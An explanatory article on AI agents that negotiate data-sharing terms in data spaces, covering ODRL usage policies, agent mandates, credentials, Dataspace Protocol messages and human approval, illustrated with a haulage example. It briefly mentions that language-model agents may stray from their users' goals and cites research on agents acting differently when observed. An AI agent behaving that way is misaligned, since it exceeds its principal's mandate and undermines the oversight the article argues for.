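# Automated negotiation of data-sharing terms between AI agents, and the human approval of the final commitment

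## Data-sharing terms and the agents that negotiate them

In automated negotiation of data-sharing terms, software agents work out what one organisation may do with another's data and what it pays for the data. One agent acts for the provider, which offers the data, and the other for the consumer, which wants to use it. The agents exchange proposals until both accept the same set of terms or one withdraws. Researchers have long studied negotiating software, but its use on data contracts is newer. This use builds on shared technical rules for exchanging data between companies and, increasingly, on language models that can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step.

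When two agents accept the same terms, the companies they represent may or may not be bound. Anyone who sets up or judges such a negotiation therefore needs to ask how the agents reach terms, how far an organisation can rely on them, and where a person should have to approve.

A haulage company might have a year of data showing where each of its lorries was and when, which a maker of route-planning software wants to buy. The buyer wants every position of every vehicle, but the haulier would rather share averages for each road and hour, because the raw traces reveal who its customers are and how often it visits them. The buyer also wants to train its models on the data. This worries the haulier more than ordinary use does, because deleting the files later does not remove what a model has learned from them. They must also agree on a price, which depends on how they settle the other two points.

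### Why organisations share data under contract

If the haulier simply sends the buyer a file, it has little practical means of stopping the buyer from passing a copy to a rival. More generally, Turkmayali (2026) writes in *Sharing data better makes AI work better and vice versa* that most valuable data sits inside organisations that will not share it without legal clarity about permitted uses and liability. A contract supplies some of that clarity and gives the provider someone to hold responsible if things go wrong.

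However, drafting a new contract and building a new technical connection for every buyer is slow. In a data space, independent organisations exchange data under shared technical and contractual rules while each keeps control of its own data. According to *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026), the idea emerged in the 2010s with the founding of the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA), an alliance of companies and research institutions that publishes rules and reference designs for data spaces. In *From Data Spaces to Agent Spaces*, Polleres, Rincon-Yanez and colleagues (2026) write that data spaces, like open data, need catalogues in which outsiders can find what exists, but are meant for data that its owners will not release unconditionally.

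Each participant in a data space uses software called a connector to publish offers, negotiate agreements and transfer data. Connectors from different makers can work together because they follow the Dataspace Protocol, a standard set of messages and states for negotiating an agreement and starting a transfer.

A connector enforces only some of the terms in a data-sharing policy. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines the Eclipse Dataspace Components, a widely used body of connector software. The software checks the policy, refuses transfers that the policy does not allow, and can cut off a transfer already under way. It does not change the contents of what it sends, and it cannot control the data after they arrive. If the policy requires the buyer to delete the data after thirty days, the buyer has to do the deleting, and its reason to comply is that the provider can sue it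 under their contract. Even in a data space full of machine-readable rules, much of the enforcement depends on the legal contract, so it matters when that contract is formed.

### What the two sides negotiate

The terms to be negotiated fall roughly into three groups, which are the characteristics of the data, the conditions of use and the price. Two companies, NEC and EverySense Japan, used this division in a demonstration with a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. *MINiDM* (Gheisari, Salas and colleagues, 2025), a negotiation framework for data marketplaces, divides the terms more finely. Its agents bargain over which part of the dataset the consumer gets, who may receive it, for how long, for what purpose, which actions they may perform on it, and the price. In the haulage trade, level of detail is a characteristic of the data and the right to train models is a condition of use.

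Conditions of use go into a usage policy, a set of machine-readable rules on what the consumer may, may not and must do with the data. Most data spaces write these policies in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) builds a policy from a few kinds of statement, which are easiest to see in an everyday arrangement such as lending a flat to a friend:

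- A **permission** allows an action: the friend may sleep in the flat.
- A **prohibition** rules one out: the friend may not sublet it.
- A **duty** requires one: the friend must water the plants.
- A **constraint** narrows the circumstances in which a rule applies: the permission to stay holds only in August.

People tend to combine several of these when they speak. *A Systematic Approach toward Extracting Technically Enforceable Policies* (Hosseinzadeh, Eitel and Jung, 2020) gives the example "use my data only for billing and delete it after ten days". The first half is a permission with a purpose constraint, and the second half is a duty with a time constraint. The haulier's policy might permit the buyer to use the tracking data, constrain that use to route planning, prohibit passing the data to other hauliers, and impose a duty to delete the raw positions when the licence ends.

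The policy can also include a price, because ODRL lets the author attach a duty to pay to a permission. ODRL does not have a ready-made term for everything two companies may want to settle, so they may have to record some of what they agree outside the policy.

### Offers, settled terms and the final commitment

An ODRL offer proposes rules and names the party that issues them, but W3C states that it grants no rights. An ODRL agreement grants rights and must also name the party that receives them. Data spaces adopt both documents. In IDSA's description of the protocol, a provider attaches at least one offer to each dataset in its catalogue, and a successful negotiation may produce an agreement.

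IDSA's glossary defines "agreement" and "data sharing contract" separately, although most people would take an agreement to mean a contract. An agreement is the policy that a provider and consumer have agreed on for a particular dataset. A data sharing contract is a "formal and legally binding agreement" between participants that contains the policies, terms and conditions. Yet Catena-X's *CX-0152 Policy Constraints For Data Exchange v1.0.0*, a standard of the car industry's data space, describes the Dataspace Protocol's messages as foundational for "legally-binding contract negotiation". The owners of two connectors could be in different legal positions in two data spaces, even if the connectors exchanged much the same messages in both.

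Naming the stages by their effect is safer. Settled terms are terms that both agents have accepted but that do not yet bind either organisation. The final commitment is the act that binds an organisation to them. Suppose the two agents in the haulage trade both accept hourly averages, no model training and a certain price. If the companies have arranged that nothing counts until a director on each side signs, these terms are settled, and the directors' signatures are the final commitment. Either side can withdraw before then. If the companies have instead agreed in advance that an agent's acceptance binds them, the commitment happens at acceptance, which leaves no time for anyone to review the deal in between. An observer who saw only the messages might not be able to tell which arrangement was in force.

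### What a negotiating agent does

A negotiating agent is software that makes, accepts and rejects offers for one party, its principal. Claremont Graduate University's *Agentic AI with dataspace superpowers* (2026) takes this relationship from economics, where a principal delegates some decisions to an agent, and notes the familiar difficulty of making sure that the agent pursues the principal's goals and stays within its permissions. The law can hold a human sales agent responsible, but Lee and Lee point out that an AI agent has no legal personality and is not a party to the contract, so the organisation that deployed it has to answer for the result.

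(The Dataspace Protocol has a "Participant Agent" as well. That is any technical system that works for a participant, an ordinary connector included. It need not involve AI or do any bargaining.)

The agent's freedom depends first on the rules of the exchange. *Automated negotiation*, an overview in the University of Southampton's repository, starts with the take-it-or-leave-it offer, which an agent can only accept or reject. With counter-proposals, an agent can change the proposed values, such as the price or the length of the licence. Under the loosest rules, it can also add new items, as a car salesman might add a year of insurance to close a sale. Counter-proposals are the most interesting case for data negotiation, because only they allow the haulier's agent to give way on detail in return for a better price.

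Agents also differ in how they make choices. A rule-based agent follows a procedure written in advance. In MINiDM, the agent turns each issue into a number, weights the numbers by importance and multiplies them into one score for the whole package. Because the numbers are multiplied, a terrible result on one issue lowers the score however good the others are. The agent's counter-offer must be better for the principal than the other side's last offer but worse for the principal than the agent's own last offer, so that each round contains a concession. It must also stay within bounds set in advance. Gheisari and colleagues call their agents "AI-driven", but the formula, the concession rule and a check against policy determine what they do.

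An agent run by a language model takes instructions in ordinary prose and composes its moves, usually with an accompanying message, as the conversation develops. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests such agents in price negotiations against a counterpart that runs on fixed parameters: a price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The language-model agent receives only a price limit, and the rest of its behaviour emerges during the bargaining.

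The haulier can inspect a rule-based agent before using it and work out how it would handle a given offer, but somebody must first express the company's preferences as numbers, and the agent can't score a proposal that nobody foresaw. A language model can read and respond to an unexpected proposal, but its response is harder to predict. Polleres and colleagues count the non-deterministic, black-box behaviour of language models among the obstacles to using them in data spaces, and warn that an agent may depart from the goals its user set. Reading such an agent's instructions is therefore a poor substitute for testing it. A designer can also combine the two approaches, using a language model to draft proposals and fixed rules to block any outside the limits.

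### The mandate and the reservation value

Whatever runs the agent, it needs a mandate, which consists of the limits and preferences that its principal gives it. IDSA's *Contract Negotiation* suggests a similar idea when it describes a connector that an organisation can extend to negotiate automatically "within a certain range".

A mandate contains limits, which the agent must never give up, and targets, which the principal would like but would trade away for enough in return. The haulier might set a limit that no data identifying drivers leaves the company, and a target that the licence lasts one year. If the agent treats the target as a limit, it rejects good deals over a few months of licence. Treating a limit as a target is worse, because the agent may then trade away something the company was never willing to give up. *MINiDM* lets the provider tag parts of the data as non-negotiable.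 *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents, instructs the model that plays the agent's user not to turn targets into requirements. When deciding whether to confirm the final deal, that model must judge the exact proposal and not reject it just because it misses a target.

The most important limit is the reservation value, the worst deal a party would still prefer to no deal. When price is the only issue, this is a single number, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. A single price no longer works when there are several issues. The haulier may accept a modest sum for hourly averages that the buyer cannot train on, but want far more for raw traces that it can. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) gives a more general definition, in which the agent scores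 every possible package and the reservation value is the score the party gets if there is no agreement. Any package that scores lower is worse for the principal than no deal.

The reservation value depends on what the principal would do without a deal. If another buyer is waiting for the tracking data, the haulier can turn down more offers. A deal can suit both sides only if some package meets both reservation values, and neither agent normally knows the other's.

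Getting these numbers from the principal is itself a problem. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* lists eliciting preferences, along with user trust, among the major challenges for negotiating software. The haulier's managers probably know what they want for the data, but they may never have considered how much extra money would make up for letting someone train a model on it. An agent that trades one issue against another needs some answer to that question.

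### The role IDSA gives a negotiation agent

IDSA's 2026 position paper on AI in data spaces describes seven roles for agents, from searching catalogues to monitoring how consumers use the data. *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments* (Turkmayali, 2026), a July summary by the paper's editor, describes a negotiation agent that proposes and counter-proposes usage policies, prices and other terms through the data space's usual negotiation flow, "with a human approving the final agreement". This agent typically works last, after other agents have found a possible partner, confirmed that the data would fill a real need and verified the offering's credentials. Each agent carries a digital credential that ties it to a legally liable organisation.

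IDSA's other guidance is more flexible. Its *Foundational concepts of a data space* describes processes "ranging from automated negotiation to manual escalation", and its *AI and Dataspaces* lets an agent automate the negotiation if the provider supports this. Otherwise, the agent sends the negotiation to a human workflow. Whether a person must approve every deal is disputed. Even the position paper's definition, as Turkmayali gives it, does not settle what the human approver should see or whether the approval itself binds the company.

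## Writing the terms and the agent's limits

Before its agent can negotiate, the haulier has to write an offer and a mandate. The offer tells the buyer's agent what the buyer can have and on what conditions. The mandate limits how far the haulier's agent may move from that offer. The buyer should never see the mandate, because a buyer who knows the lowest price the haulier would take has little reason to pay more. The haulier writes the offer in ODRL, but the mandate can take any form that the agent's software can read.

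### The haulier's offer in ODRL

Suppose the managers decide to open by offering hourly road averages for €40,000. The buyer may use them for route planning, may not train models on them, and must delete them after twelve months. For a licence starting on 1 December 2026, the deletion deadline is 30 November 2027. Here is the offer in ODRL, without the header that identifies the vocabulary. The haulier defined the names beginning with `haul:`, and the notes after the slashes must be removed before a connector reads the file.

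```
{
  "@type": "Offer",
  "uid": "haul:offer-17",
  "profile": "haul:terms",           // the haulier's own vocabulary
  "assigner": "haul:company",        // who makes the offer
  "target": "haul:hourly-averages",  // which data
  "conflict": "prohibit",            // a ban beats a permission
  "permission": [{
    "action": "use",
    "constraint": [{                 // only for route planning
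      "leftOperand": "purpose",
      "operator": "eq",
      "rightOperand": "haul:RoutePlanning"
    }],
    "duty": [{                       // pay 40,000 euros first
      "action": [{
        "rdf:value": { "@id": "odrl:compensate" },
        "refinement": [{
          "leftOperand": "payAmount",
          "operator": "eq",
          "rightOperand": { "@value": "40000.00",
                            "@type": "xsd:decimal" },
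          "unit": "haul:Euro"
        }]
      }]
    }]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{ "action": "haul:trainModel" }],
  "obligation": [{                   // delete by this date
    "action": "delete",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "dateTime",
      "operator": "lteq",
      "rightOperand": { "@value": "2027-11-30",
                        "@type": "xsd:date" }
    }]
  }]
}
```

The payment duty is attached to the permission, and the deletion duty is attached to the whole policy. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues, 2025) explains that a duty attached to a permission is a condition for the permission to take effect, while a duty attached to the whole policy is a general obligation. If the haulier moved the deletion duty into the permission, a strict reading would require the buyer to delete the data before using them.

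The ban on training needs more care, because ODRL's standard vocabulary has no action for training a model. W3C allows a community to define its own terms in an add-on called a profile, which is where `haul:trainModel` comes from. The profile has to define in words what counts as training. A route planner that adjusts its speed estimates every night from the haulier's averages is arguably learning from them, and the two companies may disagree on whether that breaks the ban. The buyer's connector also has to support the profile, so a term already shared across the data space is better than a private one.

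Training a route-planning model is also a way of using the data for route planning, so the permission and the prohibition overlap. The `conflict` line gives the prohibition priority. That rule may not hold after a negotiation, though. In *Automated Policy Negotiation*, Hochstenbach, Esteves and Verborgh point to an example in the ODRL standard in which one policy lets permissions override prohibitions, another does the reverse, and the merged policy is void. An agent that merges the two sides' policies has to settle the conflict rule as well as the other terms.

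### What the policy leaves open

ODRL handles parties, actions, dates, amounts and counts well, since software can compare two dates or two sums without knowing anything about haulage. It is much less useful for words whose meaning people dispute. Even places are difficult because, as W3C notes, there is no standard way to represent a geographic area in a policy. Two agents that both mean Germany might write it differently, so that their terms fail to match.

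The term "anonymised" is worse, because ODRL has an action for anonymising data but no test of whether it has been done well enough. The haulier could strip number plates and driver names from its raw traces and still be identifiable, because every lorry starts the day at the same depot. A measurable condition is safer, such as sharing only averages over at least ten lorries, which the haulier computes itself before anything leaves the company.

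A policy can also require something without giving the provider any way to see whether it happened. Dam, Krimbacher and Neumaier (2023), in *Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces*, collected 22 common kinds of term for a mobility data space and recorded, for each, who would have to supply the evidence and whether software could prevent a breach or only detect one. These are the ones closest to the haulier's trade:

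| Term | Who supplies the evidence | What software can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Access only within a set period | Provider | Prevent it |
| Limit on the amount of data | Provider | Prevent it |
| Payment for access | Provider | Prevent it |
| Use for one purpose only | Consumer or third party | Detect it |
| Deletion after a period | Consumer or third party | Detect it |
| Anonymisation before processing | Consumer | Detect it |
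| Attaching a policy when passing data on | Consumer | Detect it |

The haulier controls the evidence for terms about access, and depends on the buyer or an outsider for nearly everything that happens afterwards. A ban on training is not among the 22, but it belongs with the purpose limit, since it too concerns what the buyer does on its own machines. In a draft on ODRL's formal semantics, W3C builds this dependence in: software that evaluates a policy needs a description of the "state of the world", such as which actions people have already performed. The haulier's accounts can supply the fact that the buyer paid. Only the buyer, or an auditor with access to its systems, can supply the fact that it deleted the files. The offer should therefore also require proof, for example a signed deletion report within a week. (Whether anyone actually carries out such a duty is a matter for after signature.)

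How much proof to demand depends on the data. The *IDSA Rulebook* (Steinbuss, Chulani and colleagues, 2026) rates shipping information as needing medium protection, because large amounts of it can reveal business relations. For that level it suggests thorough logging, periodic automated checks and contractual remedies, with independent auditors for disputes. For highly sensitive data it recommends stronger technical measures, such as letting the consumer process the data only inside a confined environment. The haulier could reasonably treat hourly averages as needing medium protection and raw traces as highly sensitive, so that a buyer who wants more detail has to accept tighter control as well as a higher price.

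The offer above also has no rule on whether the buyer may pass on its rights. The buyer might run its route planner on another firm's servers, or its agent might have a second agent clean the data. The haulier can prohibit distribution, or permit it only if the buyer attaches the same policy to whatever it passes on. Omitting the rule is risky because different programs may interpret the omission differently. Hochstenbach and colleagues observe that when a policy language lacks formal semantics, the implementation defines what a policy means.

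### Drafting the policy with a language model

Few haulage company managers could write the policy above, and researchers have tested whether a language model can write it for them from plain instructions.

Mustafa and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o twelve descriptions of access rules, modelled on a German data space for cultural organisations. They ran each model once on each description at each of three levels of help, for a total of 108 runs. At the lowest level, the model received ODRL's ontology, the formal list of its terms and how they relate. At the next, it also received a plain-language digest with worked examples. At the highest, it then reviewed its own draft against 16 or 17 written rules. Every model scored best at this level. With the ontology alone, the models made grammatical errors. These included putting the action `use` where ODRL expects the name of something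 to compare, such as a date or a purpose, and inventing a property called `location`.

The scores are hard to rely on. The headline figure of 91.95% comes from one case, and the fraction printed beside it, 217 out of 336, is 64.6%. The measure also covers only form. It checks that a constraint has an operator but not whether it is the right one, so a policy that mistakenly allowed use *after* the expiry date instead of before it would still pass.

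A later experiment, *AgentODRL* (Zhong, Huang and Du, 2025), added a measure of meaning. The researchers wrote 70 seed cases and had a language model vary the names and settings to produce 770: 440 simple ones, 220 that contain several separate policies, and 110 in which one clause depends on another. In their system, a coordinating model sorts the incoming text, other models split it up or resolve its cross-references, and a generator writes the ODRL. A validator then returns any errors of form to the generator, for up to eight rounds. A small, specially trained model also lists the points the policy must cover, and the generator checks its draft against the list.

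The grammar score is the percentage of ODRL's formal rules that a policy does not break. For the semantic score, one language model extracts every separate point from the original text and two others grade how faithfully the policy reflects each point. In this comparison of ways to write the policy, the splitting and cross-reference steps were left out:

| Model and method | Grammar | Semantic | Semantic, dependent clauses only |
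|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ontology only | 82.1 | 89.6 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4.1, with Mustafa and colleagues' rules | 93.1 | 92.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1, with both new checks | 99.9 | 97.9 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, ontology only | 79.8 | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with Mustafa and colleagues' rules | 88.4 | 56.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with both new checks | 92.0 | 72.4 | 61.5 |

Adding the validator to the semantic check raised GPT-4.1's grammar score from 93.5 to 99.9, but its semantic score only from 97.8 to 97.9. These results suggest that a validator's error messages help a model correct the form of a policy, although Mustafa and colleagues had doubted that they would help it correct itself. The smallest model gained 4.5 points for grammar and 6.7 for semantics, but ended with 92 for grammar and only 72 for semantics. A policy can therefore be nearly correct in form and wrong in much of its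 content, so a haulier who runs a validator, gets no errors and publishes the offer has checked only its form.

Even with an average score of 97.9 per point, many policies could contain a mistake, because each policy has many points. If a policy has twelve points and each independently has a 2.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 22%. This is a rough illustration, since the graders can give partial marks and mistakes probably cluster in difficult texts. The graders are also language models, and they never grade a point that the extracting model overlooks. Error rates today are probably lower, because much stronger models now exist than those used in either experiment, but these tests can't show how much lower.

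### When the policy is wrong

A connector applies the policy as written to every buyer who accepts it. Some mistakes make the policy too strict. If the deletion duty is placed inside the permission, the software may refuse every use, in which case the buyer complains and the haulier finds the fault within a day. An agreement that is missing its type line fails in a similar way, because ODRL then treats it as a "Set", its default policy type, which grants nobody any privileges according to W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2*.

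Mistakes that make the policy too loose are more dangerous because nobody has a reason to report them. If the translation drops the ban on training, the transfer goes through, the buyer is satisfied, and the haulier may not find out until it sees what the buyer's new model can do.

Specialists also make such slips. In one of Dam and colleagues' published sample policies, the caption requires deletion "after a specific date", but the code requires it before that date. People say "delete it after twelve months" when they mean "keep it no longer than twelve months", so a translator, human or machine, has to guess.

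Rereading the code gives little protection to managers who could not have written it. It is better for them to test the policy on cases whose answers they already know. Hochstenbach and colleagues call this requirements checking, and one of their examples asks whether a person may play a song without paying for it. The haulier could ask whether the buyer may plan routes in March after paying, whether it may do so without paying, whether it may train a model, and whether it may still hold the files in December 2027. If any answer differs from what the managers expect, the policy is wrong, even if the validator accepted it. The managers should write the cases themselves, because the model that drafted the policy would probably repeat its own misreading.

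### Hard limits and preferences

The mandate's hard limits belong in ordinary code that checks every offer before the agent sends or accepts it. Its preferences, which the agent may trade away, belong in the scoring formula or the written instructions. Hochstenbach and colleagues argue that a trustworthy agent has to rely on a deterministic policy engine, which interprets the same policy the same way every time. Turkmayali reports a similar division in IDSA's position paper, where the model may propose and the policy engine authorises.

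Besides its ban on releasing data that identify drivers, the haulier might set a hard limit against selling to another haulage company. Each preference needs a price. If the haulier would rather license the data for twelve months than for eighteen, the mandate might set a charge of €1,500 for each extra month. Leaving out a hard limit can do more harm than setting a wrong price, because the haulier can lose control of its data rather than just money.

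Some limits apply to combinations of terms. The haulier might allow training on hourly averages for €150,000 or more, but never on raw traces. Code that checks price, detail and training separately could pass a forbidden package, because each value is acceptable in some other package. The check therefore has to cover the whole package, and it should also cover more than one deal. Turkmayali lists "composability" among the pressures that agents put on a data space, meaning that a permitted first step can lead to an impermissible later one. A buyer could license averages by road in one negotiation and averages by vehicle type in another, then combine them to single out the haulier's only refrigerated lorry.

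However, code cannot check a wish such as "don't upset our biggest customer". The haulier can replace it with a cruder rule that code can test, such as a list of roads to leave out near that customer's warehouses, or it can have the agent stop and ask a person. It should not treat the wish as a limit just because it is written in the prompt.

### A checklist for the mandate

A mandate is ready to use when it answers these questions:

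- Which legal entity does the agent act for, and which buyers or kinds of buyer may it deal with?
- Which datasets may it offer, and what is the finest level of detail for each?
- Which limits are absolute, and can code test every one of them?
- What is each preference worth in money or in some other term?
- What is the worst acceptable package at each level of detail, and what alternative to a deal is that based on?
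- May the agent only propose terms, or may it also accept them?
- What does it do when the other side raises something the mandate does not cover?
- When does the mandate expire, how many rounds may the agent play, and who can stop it?

Before the first negotiation, someone should also check that the limits do not contradict each other. This check requires only the limits themselves, not a buyer or any facts about the world. An agent whose limits rule out every possible package will reject every offer, which can look from outside like tough negotiating.

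A bad mandate often relies on vague terms. "Get a fair price, keep the data properly anonymised and prevent misuse" leaves the agent to decide what fair, properly and misuse mean. Other bad signs are making everything a hard limit, usually because nobody wanted to rank their wishes, and setting one minimum price for every package. Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that delegated authority fails when an agent acts, not when it receives the authority, and that it fails because somebody did not properly bound, attest, enforce, authenticate or interpret it. For example, a mandate without an end date is unbounded, and a limit that exists only in a prompt is unenforced. Attesting and authenticating concern what the other side can verify, and a private mandate does not help it verify anything.

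### Showing the other side whom the agent acts for

When an agent contacts the haulier and claims to represent the map maker, the haulier needs some way to check. IDSA's position paper proposes a Delegated Agent Participant ID for this purpose. It is a verifiable credential, which means a digitally signed statement whose signature the recipient can check. Turkmayali (2026), in *Data spaces provide the governance layer AI needs*, adds that the recipient can do so locally, without going back to the issuer. The connector checks six elements before any data transaction:

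- the organisation, as a cryptographically verified identifier of the legal entity
- the agent instance, a temporary identifier for this one session
- the model that does the agent's reasoning
- the tool profile, a list of the outside capabilities the agent may use
- the purpose scope, a machine-readable declaration of what the agent wants the data for, which has to fit the provider's usage policy
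- the assurance level, a trust rating backed by test certificates or accreditations

The organisation stays fixed, the session identifier changes with each task, and the tools change whenever someone updates the software. The design keeps these layers separate so that an auditor can tell which company, session and software version produced an action. If the map maker's agent brings in a second agent from another firm, the second agent inherits the first one's purpose scope and assurance level.

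The haulier would learn a good deal from the credential about who is requesting the data. The purpose scope is weaker evidence, because software can confirm that the declared purpose matches the offer but not that the declaration is honest. Even the matching can fail if the buyer's credential contains "logistics optimisation" and the haulier's policy contains "route planning". Steinbuss and colleagues consider a single worldwide vocabulary for data-sharing contracts impossible and expect AI to translate between vocabularies. A check that was supposed to be mechanical would then depend again on a language model's interpretation.

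None of the six elements specifies a price limit or whether the agent may accept terms or only propose them. A haulier that has verified all six still does not know whether the other party's agent may agree to €40,000. The credential also does not determine what happens legally if the agent agrees without authority.

Much of the design is also unfinished. According to Turkmayali, there is no agreed specification yet for how an organisation declares that it has delegated something to an agent, how it publishes a model and its tests for others to check, or how to govern long chains of delegation between organisations. The Coalition for Secure AI is developing an open standard that links the principal, the authority it has given and the particular agent acting. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, an Internet-Draft from August 2026, argues that no existing mechanism lets an outside organisation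 establish all of this at the moment of a request without contacting the agent's home organisation. The draft sets out requirements but deliberately proposes no solution. For now, a haulier has to ask the buyer what the buyer's agent may agree to.

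## Exchanging offers through a standard protocol

Once the haulier has published its offer, the buyer's connector can find it in the catalogue and ask for the data. The two connectors then exchange messages under the Dataspace Protocol. The protocol allows counter-offers, but at least one widely used connector does not act on them, so a company that wants its agent to negotiate terms has to arrange that separately.

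IDSA governed the protocol up to the 2024-1 edition. A working group at the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, then took over. The Eclipse Dataspace Working Group's *Dataspace Protocol* describes the 2025-1 release as stable. In *The Eclipse Dataspace Working Group (EDWG) advances two open protocols* (2025), the Eclipse Foundation announced plans to make the protocol an international standard. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 26450* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, lists 4 December 2025 as the date the protocol was registered as a draft international standard.

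The message rules below come from the 2024-1 edition. A company building for 2025-1 should check each transition against the newer text. Dataspace Builder's *Reference* also points to an automated test kit that checks whether a connector conforms to the protocol.

### The messages and the states they lead to

In IDSA's *Specification*, a negotiation moves through a series of states that both connectors track. The state changes only after one connector sends a message and the other acknowledges it. If the reply is an error, the state stays the same.

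| Message | Who sends it | State after acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Contract request | Consumer | REQUESTED |
| Contract offer | Provider | OFFERED |
| Event marked "accepted" | Consumer | ACCEPTED |
| Contract agreement | Provider | AGREED |
| Agreement verification | Consumer | VERIFIED |
| Event marked "finalized" | Provider | FINALIZED |
| Termination | Either | TERMINATED |

Any of the first six messages can also lead to TERMINATED. For example, if the two connectors detect that they hold different states, the negotiation ends and they have to begin a new one under a new identifier. If a connector receives a message that the rules forbid at that point, it must reply with an error under IDSA's *Binding*, which specifies how the messages travel over the web.

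The buyer makes a counter-offer by sending another contract request, and the haulier makes one by sending another contract offer, so counter-offers need no separate message type. The negotiation can alternate between the REQUESTED and OFFERED states until one side agrees or gives up.

Only the consumer, here the buyer, can send the "accepted" event, and only the provider, here the haulier, can send the agreement. If the haulier likes the buyer's latest proposal, it sends the agreement directly. If the buyer likes the haulier's latest proposal, it sends "accepted" and waits for the haulier to either issue the agreement or terminate the negotiation.

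### The haulage trade, message by message

Suppose the buyer wants to keep the hourly averages for eighteen months instead of twelve. The haulier's mandate values each extra month at €1,500, so six more months should add €9,000 to the €40,000 in its published offer. Under the protocol's rules, the exchange could go like this:

1. The buyer's connector sends a contract request that refers to the published offer but moves the deletion deadline to 31 May 2028 and raises the price to €42,000. The state is REQUESTED.
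2. The haulier's agent answers with a contract offer that keeps the new deadline and asks for €49,000. The state is OFFERED.
3. The buyer's agent could send another request, but decides that €49,000 is acceptable and sends the "accepted" event. The state is ACCEPTED.
4. The haulier's connector sends the agreement, which contains the complete terms, the identities of both companies and a timestamp. The state is AGREED.
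5. The buyer's connector checks that the agreement matches what its agent accepted and sends a verification. The state is VERIFIED.
6. The haulier's connector sends the "finalized" event. The state is FINALIZED, and the buyer can now get the data.

Either side could have sent a termination during these steps without giving a reason. An agent whose counterpart withdraws may therefore never learn whether the price was too high or the other company's network had failed.

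By step 4 the terms are settled, but whether the agreement message also binds the two companies depends on arrangements outside the protocol.

None of these messages transfers money. The haulier's offer makes payment a condition of using the data, but the connectors can reach FINALIZED before the buyer has paid anything. The haulier therefore has to link its connector to its accounts, or hold back the final message until the money arrives.

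A buyer who is happy with the published offer can send a contract request with the terms unchanged, and the haulier replies with the agreement. This deal skips the OFFERED and ACCEPTED states, so a company that planned to have a manager review every deal at ACCEPTED would miss it.

Connectors also have to cope with lost messages. An early design note on GitHub describes a consumer's connector that sends a request, crashes before it records the provider's acknowledgement, then restarts and sends the request again. Because a contract request can either open a negotiation or make a counter-offer, the provider's connector must reliably recognise the repeat. Otherwise the haulier could end up with two negotiations over the same data.

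### Decisions the protocol leaves to each company

The protocol lets the haulier answer an offer of €42,000 with one of €49,000, but it does not specify whether that is a sensible reply. It includes no bargaining strategy, no rule on price and no limit on the number of rounds, and it does not require a person to approve anything. A badly instructed agent could therefore sell a year of tracking data for one euro without breaking the protocol's rules.

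IDSA's reference architecture, a general design for data spaces, allows people to take part in a negotiation. According to its section *3.4.3 Contract Negotiation*, a connector that receives a valid request "may notify interested users or systems" and give them a way to respond. A person or separate software can then agree, reject or propose different terms. If a participant rejects the contract, the negotiation ends and connected users or systems receive a notice.

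Because the passage uses the word "may", a connector that notifies nobody still fits the design, and so does one that sends every request to a pricing program. The passage comes from the fourth edition of the architecture, and IDSA's *IDS Reference Architecture Model 5* (2026) previews the next edition.

Developers have filled this gap in different ways. The documentation of dataLOFT, a data-space platform, describes connector software called RUN-DSP that submits each change of state to a separate program, the contract service, for approval. A company can put its price rules in the contract service or have it wait for a manager's answer. The platform also supplies a demonstration contract service that approves every change without checking any policy. If a company left this version in place, its connector would work but would accept any terms.

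*EVES 005*, a specification from the German automotive simulation association ASCS, restricts the terms by requiring companies to start from pre-approved contract templates. This leaves an agent less room to invent terms, which helps with routine licences but makes unusual ones harder. The finished contract becomes a signed credential with an entry in a blockchain registry. Some state changes can happen automatically, while others involve a user.

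### What one connector does with changed terms

The exchange over eighteen months follows the protocol, but it would probably fail on the Eclipse connector, one of the best known. *A Service Architecture for Dataspaces* (2025) explains that an offer in this software links a dataset to a usage policy and an access policy. The access policy determines which other connectors can see the offer. The provider stores both policies before negotiation begins.

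Lee and Lee tested what a consumer can obtain by departing from such an offer. They ran twelve negotiations on version 0.13.0 of Tractus-X EDC, a version of the Eclipse software for the car industry's data space:

| What the consumer's side did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked for an offer or dataset that did not exist | The provider's connector refused before opening a negotiation |
| Asked for wider permissions, in four requests | The provider's connector took each request but sent an agreement containing its own published policy, which the consumer's connector refused |
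| Asked for a narrower permission, in one request | The same |
| Quoted an old offer after the provider had widened its terms | It received the wider terms |
| Quoted an offer identifier with an invented final part | The provider's connector accepted it, because the parts that named the offer's definition and the dataset were valid |

The provider's connector built every agreement from the policy it had stored at the time, not from the text the consumer sent. All three completed negotiations produced exactly the stored policy.

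In the haulage trade, the buyer's request for eighteen months at €42,000 would therefore come back as an agreement for twelve months at €40,000. The buyer's connector would detect the difference and reject the agreement. The buyer's counter-offer might never reach the haulier's agent, which then could not reply with €49,000.

This behaviour fits poorly with IDSA's definition of AGREED, in which the provider has accepted the latest offer. But it protects the provider well, because a buyer's agent, however persuasive or malicious, cannot add a looser clause to the contract by editing the request. The buyer's protection is weaker. Unless the buyer's own connector compares the terms, a buyer who asked for one set could end up with an agreement to another.

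A connector may reject the haulier's ban on model training if its vocabulary lacks that term. Lee and Lee found that the unmodified connector rejected a policy for this reason. To add one new duty, they changed eighteen lines in four existing files and wrote two new files. The duty then passed through a real negotiation and appeared in both parties' copies of the agreement. The haulier's term is a prohibited action rather than a duty, so the work might differ, but the haulier should still test its private vocabulary on both connectors before any agent starts negotiating.

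### Haggling by publishing a new offer

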